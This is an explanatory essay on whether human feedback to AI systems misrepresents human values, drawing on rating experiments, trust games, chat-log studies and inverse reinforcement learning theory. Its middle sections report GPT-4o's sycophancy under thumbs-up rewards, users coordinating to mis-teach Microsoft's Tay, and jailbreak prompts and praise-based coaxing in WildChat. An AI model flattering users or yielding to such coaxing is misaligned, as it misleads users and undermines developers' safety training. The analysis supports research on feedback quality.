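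Displaying the numbers was the most effective change, but it is also the hardest to use in practice. The researchers could do it only because they had invented the scoring rules, and nobody has such rules for judging how helpful an answer is. Developers of language models could easily reword a question, but rewording had the weakest effect. Even a rater who follows the assumed formula perfectly may have selfish preferences, which the reward model would then learn more accurately.

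### Who raters think wrote the text

People who label a language model's answers generally know that a machine wrote them. Several recent experiments changed what raters believed about a text's author while keeping the text the same, and their results suggest how this knowledge could affect labelers' judgments.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 Americans rate the logic of 32 news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each participant saw either the same description of the author with every comment or no description at all. Regardless of the description, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance.

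| Description of the author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The label made little difference to ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84, so raters didn't mark down everything they thought came from an AI. They were lenient toward bad arguments they thought came from a person, and judged those they thought came from an AI about as strictly as unlabeled ones. Participants in the two lenient groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign of less careful thought.

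Raters scored sound comments about 1.3 points higher than fallacious ones when they believed an AI had written them, and about 0.5 points higher when they believed a human had. This could help training, because labelers who know they are judging an AI may notice bad reasoning more reliably.

Raters have also favored texts labeled as human-written. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with passages by GPT-4. Queneau's book retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and GPT-4 attempted the same styles. People chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers swapped the labels.

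These numbers fit the Bradley-Terry model well. Let $q$ be the reward advantage of GPT-4's text and $b$ the bonus for a human label over an AI one. Correct labels give $q - b = \ln(0.478/0.522) \approx -0.09$, and swapped labels give $q + b = \ln(0.615/0.385) \approx 0.47$, so $b \approx 0.28$ and $q \approx 0.19$. This value of $q$ predicts that people will choose GPT-4's text about 55% of the time without labels, which matches the observed rate.

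A fixed bonus of this kind cancels out when raters compare two AI answers, because both carry the same label. It would matter if developers mixed human and AI answers and raters knew which was which. The effect Nahar and colleagues found wouldn't cancel in the same way, because the label changed the gap between good and bad texts.

The size of the bonus is also uncertain because the human label gave Queneau's name and the AI label gave GPT-4's, so some readers may have favored a famous writer rather than humans in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with AI models as judges.

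Those models had an even stronger preference for supposedly human writing. Swapping the labels changed their choices by 34 percentage points, compared with 14 for people. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from people during training, partly through preference data. If so, raters' attitudes to machines would have passed into the trained system, but the experiment can't separate the effect of preference data from that of the vast amount of human writing the models also learned from. The three models that Nahar and colleagues tested, however, gave much the same ratings whatever the label.

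In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated the overall quality of AI-written relationship advice higher than that of human-written advice, regardless of which author the label named. However, 31% failed a check of whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the label.

Research on moral questions has studied advice more than ratings. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Earlier studies reviewed in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people follow ethical advice from AI about as much as advice from humans. A labeler who accepts a model's moral reasoning that easily may approve of it without checking it against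 their own values, though neither result comes from labeling work.

### The missing link between the games and RLHF

None of these experiments measured whether people give more selfish feedback to an AI than to a human. Suppose someone asks for help selling a car with a faulty gearbox, and a labeler chooses between an advertisement that mentions the fault and one that hides it. Choosing the second puts the seller's money ahead of the buyer's interests. The game experiments would bear directly on RLHF if labelers made that choice more often when training an AI than when training a human assistant. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

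The result is hard to predict. People feel less guilt about exploiting a machine, but the buyer in this example is human whether a person or a machine writes the advertisement. In the ultimatum games run by Treiman and colleagues, people insisted more on fairness when they were training an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite that research as evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgments to teach a model a norm. But the players were responding to offers of money rather than comparing answers.

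## Observations of people using deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers told participants who their partner was, what was at stake and sometimes that a machine would learn from them. People who use a music app or a chatbot have to guess much of this, and they have their own reasons for pressing a button or typing a complaint. Companies can collect far more data from these users than any laboratory can from its participants, but the data are harder to interpret.

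### Pressing "like" to steer an algorithm

Recommender systems choose songs, videos or products for people based on their past behavior. Designers usually assume that a "like" depends on the song and not on the algorithm that suggested it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024). They built their own music player and picked the songs at random, because recommendations on a real platform change as people react to them, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Their evidence therefore comes from an imitation of a deployed system.

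The researchers recruited 750 people and analyzed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was meant to find out what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information.

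People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on controls such as pause. Both groups knew that an algorithm would learn from them, so the differences come from having a personal stake in the result.

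Participants who were told that likes matter may have taken it as a hint to press the button. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing, although nobody had mentioned those buttons to either group. This is good evidence that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but it doesn't show that their feedback was false. Someone who rates twice as many songs may rate all of them honestly, and the main results add likes and dislikes together, so they can't show whether anyone pressed like on a song they hated.

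In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described steering the algorithms on their own platforms, 28% didn't, and the other answers were unclear. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others held back likes from songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of similar ones. The percentages are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimate of 47% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have encouraged people to report it.

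Steering can help a system or mislead it, depending on what the system needs to know. Suppose a person's enjoyment of a song is $u$, and the effect they expect a like to have on later recommendations is worth $v$ to them. With the standard choice formula,

$$P(\text{like}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+v)}}$$

Someone who enjoys a song ($u = 1$) but dreads hearing ten more like it ($v = -2$) will like it 27% of the time instead of 73%. A system that ignores $v$ will infer that $u$ is −1. That estimate is right for deciding whether to play more such songs, so the person's reluctance to like the song helps there, but it is wrong for compiling a list of the person's favorites. The old data also become misleading if designers change the algorithm so that one like no longer triggers a run of similar songs.

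Cen and colleagues point out that this can spoil the tests companies use to compare algorithms. A new algorithm might collect more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are working harder to correct it.

### Teaching a chatbot to offend

The people who mis-taught Tay, Microsoft's 2016 Twitter chatbot, wanted it to misbehave, whereas listeners who steer a recommender usually want it to work better for them. Tay's users had reason to think it was learning from them, because its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. *IA y confianza* (2025), a case study from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, recounts how one user suggested that Jews had probably carried out the September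 11 attacks, and Tay soon asserted it as fact.

Some of Tay's offensive messages may not have involved learning, because its "repeat after me" function let users make it post almost anything. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, but Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. The episode is strong evidence that some people will deliberately mis-teach a machine, but much weaker evidence of how common this is or how much Tay learned.

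### Thumbs-up for flattery

Users can also make a system worse without meaning to. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025, its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI wrote that it believed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had combined with other changes to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

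The company's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and it launched the update because of the users' positive reactions. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release. Measuring whether people like a model won't reveal this problem if they like being flattered.

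The case supports the idea that users sometimes reward flattery, but it does not allow a precise estimate of how much their ratings mattered. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The case also does not show selfishness, because someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up takes nothing from the machine and might reward a flattering human just as readily.

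### Most users don't complain

Two public collections of chat logs let outside researchers study how people react to chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations, gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a website where visitors could compare chatbots.

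Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat as having no clear feedback (82%), negative feedback (17%) or positive feedback (1%). Liu and colleagues labeled about 100 conversations from the two collections by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages, though praise was again rare.

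Much of this gap comes from what the researchers counted as feedback and which conversations they sampled. Liu and colleagues treated a rephrased request or a request for clarification as negative feedback. Their WildChat conversations were also unusually long, and their LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset of exchanges already known to contain feedback. But automated counts may be too low, since GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the feedback that humans had labeled in the same conversations.

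Users who don't complain aren't necessarily satisfied. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures, such as wrong answers or answers to a different question, in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found a failure in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Another 12% were visible, and the rest were mixed.

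Many of these users had little opportunity to complain. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so leaving was the only reaction a log could record. In longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign dropped to 50%. The failure labels also were not checked against human labels. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of Claude's labels, but both models worked from the same summary of each conversation.

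Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell substantially, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The original logs are better evidence that a developer who counts every conversation without a complaint as a success would reward many failures in training.

### When users reward the wrong answer

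The feedback that people do give can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. When they read the conversations, they saw users praising models for complying with inappropriate requests. Some used praise as part of jailbreaking, which means coaxing a model into breaking its safety rules.

The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to favor the kinds of answers that had drawn praise and avoid the kinds that had drawn complaints. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS data and to 24.3 after training on WildChat data. Mistral's score hardly changed with the LMSYS data and improved considerably with the WildChat data.

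Refusals cause a related problem, because users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found 572 such complaints among the roughly 186,000 labeled examples they used to train a reward model. Correcting these examples, only 0.3% of the data, had a large effect on a smaller version of the model.

| Test of the reward model | Complaints left as they were | Complaints corrected |
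|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is unsafe | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The correction raised the average of the two scores from about 63% to 81%, but it also made the model more likely to prefer refusing a harmless request. Han and colleagues found the same bias at Meta, where their model for predicting hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

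Refusals aren't a major cause of complaints overall. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 3% of responses, and about as often before praise as before complaints. Rare feedback can still matter a great deal when a reward model is trained on almost no other evidence about some type of request.

Complaints about refusals are also the behavior in these logs that most resembles the selfishness seen in economic games. Someone who insists on a dangerous answer may be putting their own wishes ahead of other people's safety. But the potential victims are those other people, not the machine, and the same person might be just as annoyed with a human expert who refused.

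### Learning from the next message

Despite these problems, training on ordinary conversations can work. Peng and colleagues built a reward model without comparisons from paid labelers, and it matched or beat established reward models on several benchmarks. It did best on a test of whether a reward model can score an answer independently of its style and length. For a given amount of data, it also improved when the data came from ten times as many users. Adding users can average out individual quirks, but not a bias that most users share, such as a dislike of being refused.

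Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a reward model altogether. Their method shows a language model the user's next message and recalculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been if the model had known what the user was going to write. The learning signal for a word is

$$A = \ln \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

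Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted one word. If the probability of continuing after "Yes" falls from 0.4 to 0.1 once the model has seen the objection, the signal is $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.4, and training makes the model less likely to continue. If the next message is about something else, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing.

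The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general answer quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the model improved less and became slightly worse at difficult math and coding prompts.

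This method also relies on a model of the human, even though it never calculates a reward for an answer. It assumes that the user's next message shows how the answer should have been better. A request for a more misleading answer gives the same form of signal as a request for a shorter one, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself separate benign feedback from adversarial feedback. They also tested whether a model could adapt to one person's tastes, and it did so within about 50 exchanges. But the users were simulated by AI models, with fixed preferences and no reason to troll the system or steer it strategically.

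### Rudeness, testing and jailbreaks

How much adversarial behavior the logs contain depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| WildChat user messages that at least one of two toxicity detectors flagged | 10.5% |
| WildChat user messages that both detectors flagged | 3.7% |
| WildChat user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged as harassment | 0.7% |
| LMSYS conversations that OpenAI's detector flagged for any reason | 5.4% |
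| LMSYS conversations that it flagged for harassment | 2.1% |

None of these figures measures rudeness to a chatbot. The detectors classify messages by content, not by target, so a request for a story with an abusive character could count as harassment. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual. The LMSYS figures also include conversations in which only the chatbot's words were offensive. But Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations that the detector had missed.

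Jailbreaking is easier to recognize because many users copy their prompts from the internet. Zhao and colleagues found almost 10,000 uses of the seven most prominent of these prompts. They came from at most about 1,300 users, or 0.6% of the IP addresses in the collection. For one prompt, 211 people accounted for 3,903 uses, an average of more than 18 each. The true number of jailbreakers must be higher, since many people write their own prompts. But if developers give every conversation equal weight in training, a few persistent users can have influence far out of proportion to their number.

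It is harder to tell how many people were just testing the models. The LMSYS website attracted visitors by publishing rankings of chatbots, and Liu and colleagues note that its conversations contain more odd cases and poorly defined tasks than WildChat's. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk, so some of the LMSYS conversations may not reflect a person's behavior in the moment.

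### No human partner for comparison

Chat logs can't show whether people treat chatbots worse than they treat humans, however accurately insults are counted, because the logs include only conversations with chatbots. In their study, Karpus and colleagues could compare people who had a human partner with people who had an AI partner. A user who writes "wrong, do it again" to a chatbot might never be that rude to a colleague, or might write that way to everyone.

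The users also chose to take part. Zhao and colleagues believe that most of their users had links to the IT community, because the chatbot ran on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They add that the chatbot's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. Users had to agree to have their chats published, which may have kept away people with private questions. On the LMSYS website, the share of conversations in which the detector flagged a user's message ranged from about 2% for GPT-3.5 to 23% for one version of Vicuna. Such a large difference within one site suggests that these rates depend as much on who uses which model, and for what, as on how people treat machines in general.

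Users' motives are just as hard to infer. A user who replies "No, try again" may have found a mistake, may be testing whether the model backs down from a correct answer, or may hope it will break a rule the second time. Some users may be trying to train the model, as many participants in Treiman's experiments did. WildChat's consent form mentioned research and product development, but the logs don't record who read it or whether it affected what they wrote.

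Most chats also lack the kind of choice researchers need to estimate an altruism weight. Unlike a player in a dictator game, a chatbot user who asks for a recipe or a bug fix gives up nothing for the machine, whether they are polite or rude, so the record doesn't show what they would or wouldn't give up.

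## Whether the data misrepresent human values

In the American trust game, 75% of second movers repaid a human's trust and 34% repaid an AI's. A system that learns only from the games with AI will produce a low estimate of these people's concern for others. Whether that estimate is wrong depends on the assumptions behind it and on what the system uses it for.

### From a choice to a number

A second mover who repays trust leaves both players with 70 points. One who doesn't takes 100 and leaves the partner with nothing. Suppose people care about their own points plus $w$ times the partner's. Repaying is then worth $70 + 70w$, which is better than taking the 100 by $70w - 30$. Suppose also that people choose by the usual logistic formula, with a sensitivity of 0.05 per point:

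$$P(\text{repay}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.05\,(70w-30)}}$$

The 0.05 is an assumption that nobody measured in the experiment. It means that a person picks an option 73% of the time if it is 20 points better than the alternative. Solving for $w$ gives

$$w = \frac{30 + 20\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}}{70}$$

With a human partner, $P$ is 0.75 and $w$ is about 0.74, compared with 0.34 and about 0.24 with an AI partner. A model fitted only to the AI games would predict that people repay each other 34% of the time, less than half the actual rate of 75%.

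Both weights describe an imaginary average player. Each participant chose only once, so the 75% could mean that everyone repays three times in four, or that three quarters of people always repay. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually interpret such data differently: a person's choices may only look random because the researcher can't observe the reasons for them. The formula above treats all those reasons as noise.

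### One choice can't fix two unknowns

A different assumed sensitivity gives different weights.

| Assumed sensitivity per point | $w$ toward humans | $w$ toward AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.21 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Every row fits the data perfectly. In the top row, people value a stranger's money more than their own and slightly dislike an AI getting any. In the bottom row, they treat the stranger and the AI almost alike. The choices determine only the sensitivity multiplied by $70w - 30$, so a smaller value of one can make up for a larger value of the other.

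A second choice with different stakes can separate sensitivity from weight. In the Reciprocity game that Karpus and colleagues invented, player one gives up the equivalent of 50 points by splitting the stars, and the partner gains 50. People did this 43% of the time with a human and 22% with an AI. If sensitivity and weight are the same in both games, $w$ is about 0.85 toward humans and 0.09 toward AI, a wider gap than before. These values fit the data perfectly, but two equations can usually be solved for two unknowns, so the fit doesn't show that the assumptions are right. The two games also had different players.

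A wrong sensitivity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of possible behaviors unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, provided the system allows the rescaled reward. The calculation above doesn't allow rescaling because it fixes the value of a person's own point at exactly 1, so the whole error ends up in $w$.

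The ranking within the trust game is the same for every sensitivity in the table, because $w$ is always above the threshold of 0.43 for humans and below it for AI. In other games, the ranking may depend on the sensitivity assumed. For example, if giving up 45 points would bring a partner 70, a system that assumed a sensitivity of 0.05 would conclude that people should give to a human, and one that assumed 0.10 would conclude that they shouldn't.

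Researchers who study travel have the same difficulty estimating how much people would pay to save an hour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of that work, notes that the estimate requires the scale to be fixed and the measured influences to be unrelated to the hidden ones. It also warns that if a model leaves out part of the situation, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints. In the trust game, a belief that nobody will receive the AI's money would look like a low $w$.

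### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Even with unlimited data, behavior alone can't reveal values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behavior using a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes). They prove that for any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward.

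A player who keeps the 100 points when the partner is an AI may care little about the AI's points and have chosen well. The player may also care a great deal but have chosen badly, out of habit or thoughtlessness, or may want as few points as possible and be very bad at achieving that. All three explanations fit the choice, and each can be extended to fit whatever the player does next.

Scientists usually respond to this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help. One very short explanation is that people want nothing and just do what they do. Another is that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. Both need little more than a description of the behavior, which any explanation has to include.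 Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which the person wants the exact opposite and always acts against those wants. The counterpart is barely longer, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones because they have to specify many details about human biases. Their proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. Neither weakness affects the basic point. To infer values from behavior, a designer has to add normative assumptions (beliefs about which wants are plausible and what counts as a mistake) that no amount of observation can supply.

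People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. Hardly anyone would believe the player hates points. But reasonable people can disagree about whether the player doesn't care about the AI or cares but acted thoughtlessly.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes assuming that people's errors come mostly from limited time and thinking capacity. This assumption rules out the absurd explanations, and it means a learning system should give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. This weighting is sensible in general, but it doesn't favor either set of trust-game choices. In their analysis, Karpus and colleagues found that the gap isn't explained by people deciding more deliberately with AI and more intuitively with humans.

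### How wrong can the human model be?

Designers will never have a perfect human model, so it matters how fast error in the inferred reward grows with error in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a human model can be almost exactly right and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behavior departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

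The good news applies when behavior responds smoothly to what people want, so that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate lover switch to vanilla. In that case, on average,

$$(\text{error in the reward})^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $D$ measures how far people's behavior is from what the model predicts for someone with their true values, and $c$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the reward. Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed. A system that assumed the players were experts inaccurately inferred where they were trying to land, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its human model more like the real players.

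The trust game result fits the theorem but isn't reassuring. If people's choices with humans show the true $w$, and a system assumes that people treat an AI the same way, $D$ is about 0.37 and $c$ is about 2.3. The bound then allows an error in $w$ of up to 0.57, and the actual error is 0.50. Small mistakes in the human model do little damage, but this system makes a large one by predicting 75% when the answer is 34%.

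Skalse and Abate offer a more lenient test. If people choose the best option more often than any other, a system that assumes the logistic formula will at least identify that option correctly, even if their errors follow some other pattern. American second movers fail this test because they usually took the 100 points from an AI, although repaying is the better option by the values they showed toward humans. Japanese second movers pass, since 56% repaid an AI and 66% repaid a human. A system trained on their choices toward an AI would estimate $w$ at 0.50 instead of 0.62 but would still correctly infer that these players should repay a human.

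It also matters whether the designer knows what kind of departure to expect. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which a system inferred rewards from the behavior of people with various irrational habits. Wrongly assuming that these people were merely noisy harmed the system's inferences far more than the habits themselves did. One simulated person, who could see only a few steps ahead, went for a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. The system concluded that the nearby reward must be about as good. By the same logic, the machine penalty may be much less of a problem for a system that expects it.

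If a designer assumes the wrong rule, the output may not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that standard methods still produce a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's actual reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a different error, which is mistaking what people want as a means for what they want for its own sake. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common reward learning methods can't tell which. In the paper's example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate stage to reach a valuable goal. If the learned reward treats that stage as even slightly desirable for its own sake, the agent can stay there permanently, which is the worst possible outcome.

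They prove this only for their own example, though they expect the problem to be common. It could easily affect records of how people treat machines. Some of Treiman's participants may have refused low offers to teach an AI to be fair. A system that treated refusal as a goal in itself would keep refusing low offers on their behalf even when there was no AI left to teach, losing them money each time.

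### The case that the data distort values

Suppose someone keeps the 100 points because they think nobody will receive the machine's share. If they are mistaken, the choice doesn't reflect what they value, since they would have wanted to know that someone would receive it. The numbers are consistent with this explanation. A person with a $w$ of 0.74 would repay an AI 34% of the time, without caring any less about others, if they thought there was about a one in three chance that somebody would get its points.

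In the original trust game, this belief was correct because nobody received the AI's points. Outside the laboratory, it is often wrong. For example, a shop loses money when a customer tricks its sales bot into giving a discount. The research on human beneficiaries found that people tend to form whatever belief about a machine's earnings lets them keep more for themselves.

People may also act in ways that they would reject after thinking it over. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes this point about clicks and shares, which record what users do but not necessarily what they want. The trust game shows little sign of this problem, though. Someone who regretted exploiting an AI would presumably feel guilty, but Americans reported less guilt about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a human.

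Calling the data distorted also assumes that choices with human partners show people's true values, which is doubtful. Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt and fear of disapproval may help keep people cooperative. Drivers let each other in partly to avoid angry looks, which a self-driving car can't give. If some of the 75% comes from such pressure, a $w$ of 0.74 overstates how much people care about a stranger's money. Deciding which partner brings out the real value takes a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the choices alone don't show it.

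Calling the data distorted is justified when people are wrong about who bears the loss, but it is much less convincing as a description of the whole gap between how people treat human and machine partners.

### The case that the data are right about machines

Karpus and colleagues ask readers to imagine a self-driving car with no passengers waiting to join a line of traffic. Letting the car in delays a driver by a few seconds and may not help anyone. They acknowledge that it may often be rational to have no qualms about exploiting a machine without feelings. On this view, a low $w$ toward AI accurately reflects how people value machines, and the mistake is to infer from it how they value other people.

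Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss models in which people put weight on how well others' preferences are satisfied. Points can satisfy a human partner's preferences, but a simple program has no preferences. In such a model, even a very generous person has no reason to give the program points.

But if the AI's points counted for nothing, the formula with a sensitivity of 0.05 predicts that 18% of second movers would repay, whereas 34% did. A lower sensitivity of 0.022 would raise the prediction to 34%, but it would also imply a $w$ of 1.14 toward humans, and few people value a stranger's money more than their own. Anyone who thinks the AI's points count for nothing would therefore have to say that people choose more randomly with machines than with humans.

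The Japanese results are harder for this view to explain, since most second movers repaid an AI although nobody received its points. The view also implies that the gap should disappear when someone receives the money. In the American experiments, second movers still exploited an AI that earned money for an institution, although Karpus and colleagues point out that an institution isn't the same as a particular person. In the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, the money did go to a particular person, and the gap was small but didn't disappear. The machine's inability to use money probably explains much of the gap, but something else must explain the rest.

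### The case that there is no single weight

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people evaluate their options by several standards, such as fairness, loyalty or cost, then work out how to trade these off in the situation at hand, and only then decide. They reject the idea that people have a fixed set of preferences for researchers to uncover. The trade-off can change with the situation, even if the person makes no error and their values stay the same.

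The experiments by Karpus and colleagues provide a good test of this that needs no assumption about sensitivity. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's score by 30 points and raises the partner's by 70, whatever the partner does. A second mover in the trust game faces the same trade. If people gave other humans' points a fixed weight, they would cooperate equally often in both games. But 75% repaid a human in the trust game and only 49% cooperated with one in the prisoner's dilemma, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

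People's expectations of their partner seem to affect whether they cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42 of the 59 players who expected a human partner to cooperate did so themselves, compared with 7 of the other 41. Some of this difference may come from people assuming that others think as they do, but it fits the idea that people cooperate to return a kindness, a motive that a fixed weight on the partner's points can't represent.

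With AI partners, the rates in the two games were almost the same, at 34% and 36%. A system trained only on these games would infer a consistent weight of about 0.25, and its data would contain no evidence against that estimate.

People predict each other's behavior in new situations reasonably well, and they couldn't learn to do this from past choices if every situation had its own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that preferences are that specific. They accept learned rewards in narrow settings where people readily trade one thing against another, such as buying groceries. They think such rewards are "unlikely to generalize beyond that context", but they argue for this and don't measure it. A few facts about the situation, such as whether the partner has already cooperated and whether anyone will receive the money, might explain most of the variation in people's choices.

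This view has the most support, because results from games between humans already contradict the idea of a single weight. It is also compatible with what is right in the other views, since a partner that can't use money is one kind of situation, and a false belief about the money can still mislead a person in any situation.

The views imply different ways for an AI system to treat other machines on a person's behalf. If the data distort values, the system should be about as generous to machines as the person is to people. If the data accurately reflect the person's values toward machines, the system should keep the money for the person. If the weight depends on the situation, the system needs more information before it decides. None of the views supports using a weight of 0.24 toward people.

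### The harm depends on transfer

A system that deals only with machines can safely use the 0.24 estimate, at least to predict what people will do in this game. The estimate becomes harmful when the system applies it to dealings with people. But the main reason to infer values is to apply them to new situations, since a record of behavior would be enough if the situation never changed.

Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records are little help in predicting how people would behave under a lower tax. Economists instead estimated what car owners value from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under other taxes. This works only if the inferred values don't depend on the tax. Fewer things can go wrong when inferred values are used in the same setting the data came from. For example, Google Maps inferred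 drivers' route preferences from 110 million trips and uses them to recommend routes.

In the trust game, carrying the estimate over does more damage than one would expect from the 34%. Suppose an AI assistant plays as second mover for someone, against a human, and maximizes what it thinks the person values. With a $w$ of 0.24, repaying is worth about 87 and taking the 100 is worth 100, so the assistant takes the 100 every time, though the person would have repaid more often than not. With a $w$ of 0.74, repaying is worth about 122, so the assistant always repays.

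RLHF can have the same effect by degrees. As *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes, training multiplies the original probability of each output by

$$e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. Suppose an assistant starts out equally likely to repay or not, and trains on the reward with a $w$ of 0.24. With $\lambda = 20$ it ends up repaying 34% of the time, like the people in the data. With $\lambda = 5$ it repays 7% of the time, and with $\lambda = 1$ almost never.

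The error changes the assistant's decision only when the cost is between 24% and 74% of the benefit. With either weight, the assistant would give up 10 points so that a human gets 70, but would refuse to give up 60. An assistant could also make the opposite mistake. If it learned a weight of 0.74 from dealings between people, it would give up 30 of its owner's points so that a program gets 70, even though the program can't use them.

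Good results in one setting do not guarantee good results in another. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard human models, even when correct, can guarantee the right behavior once actions have different consequences than in the training environment. Hong and colleagues note that some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward. A developer who tested the assistant only against other machines would find that it behaved as its owner would, but would learn nothing about how it treats people.

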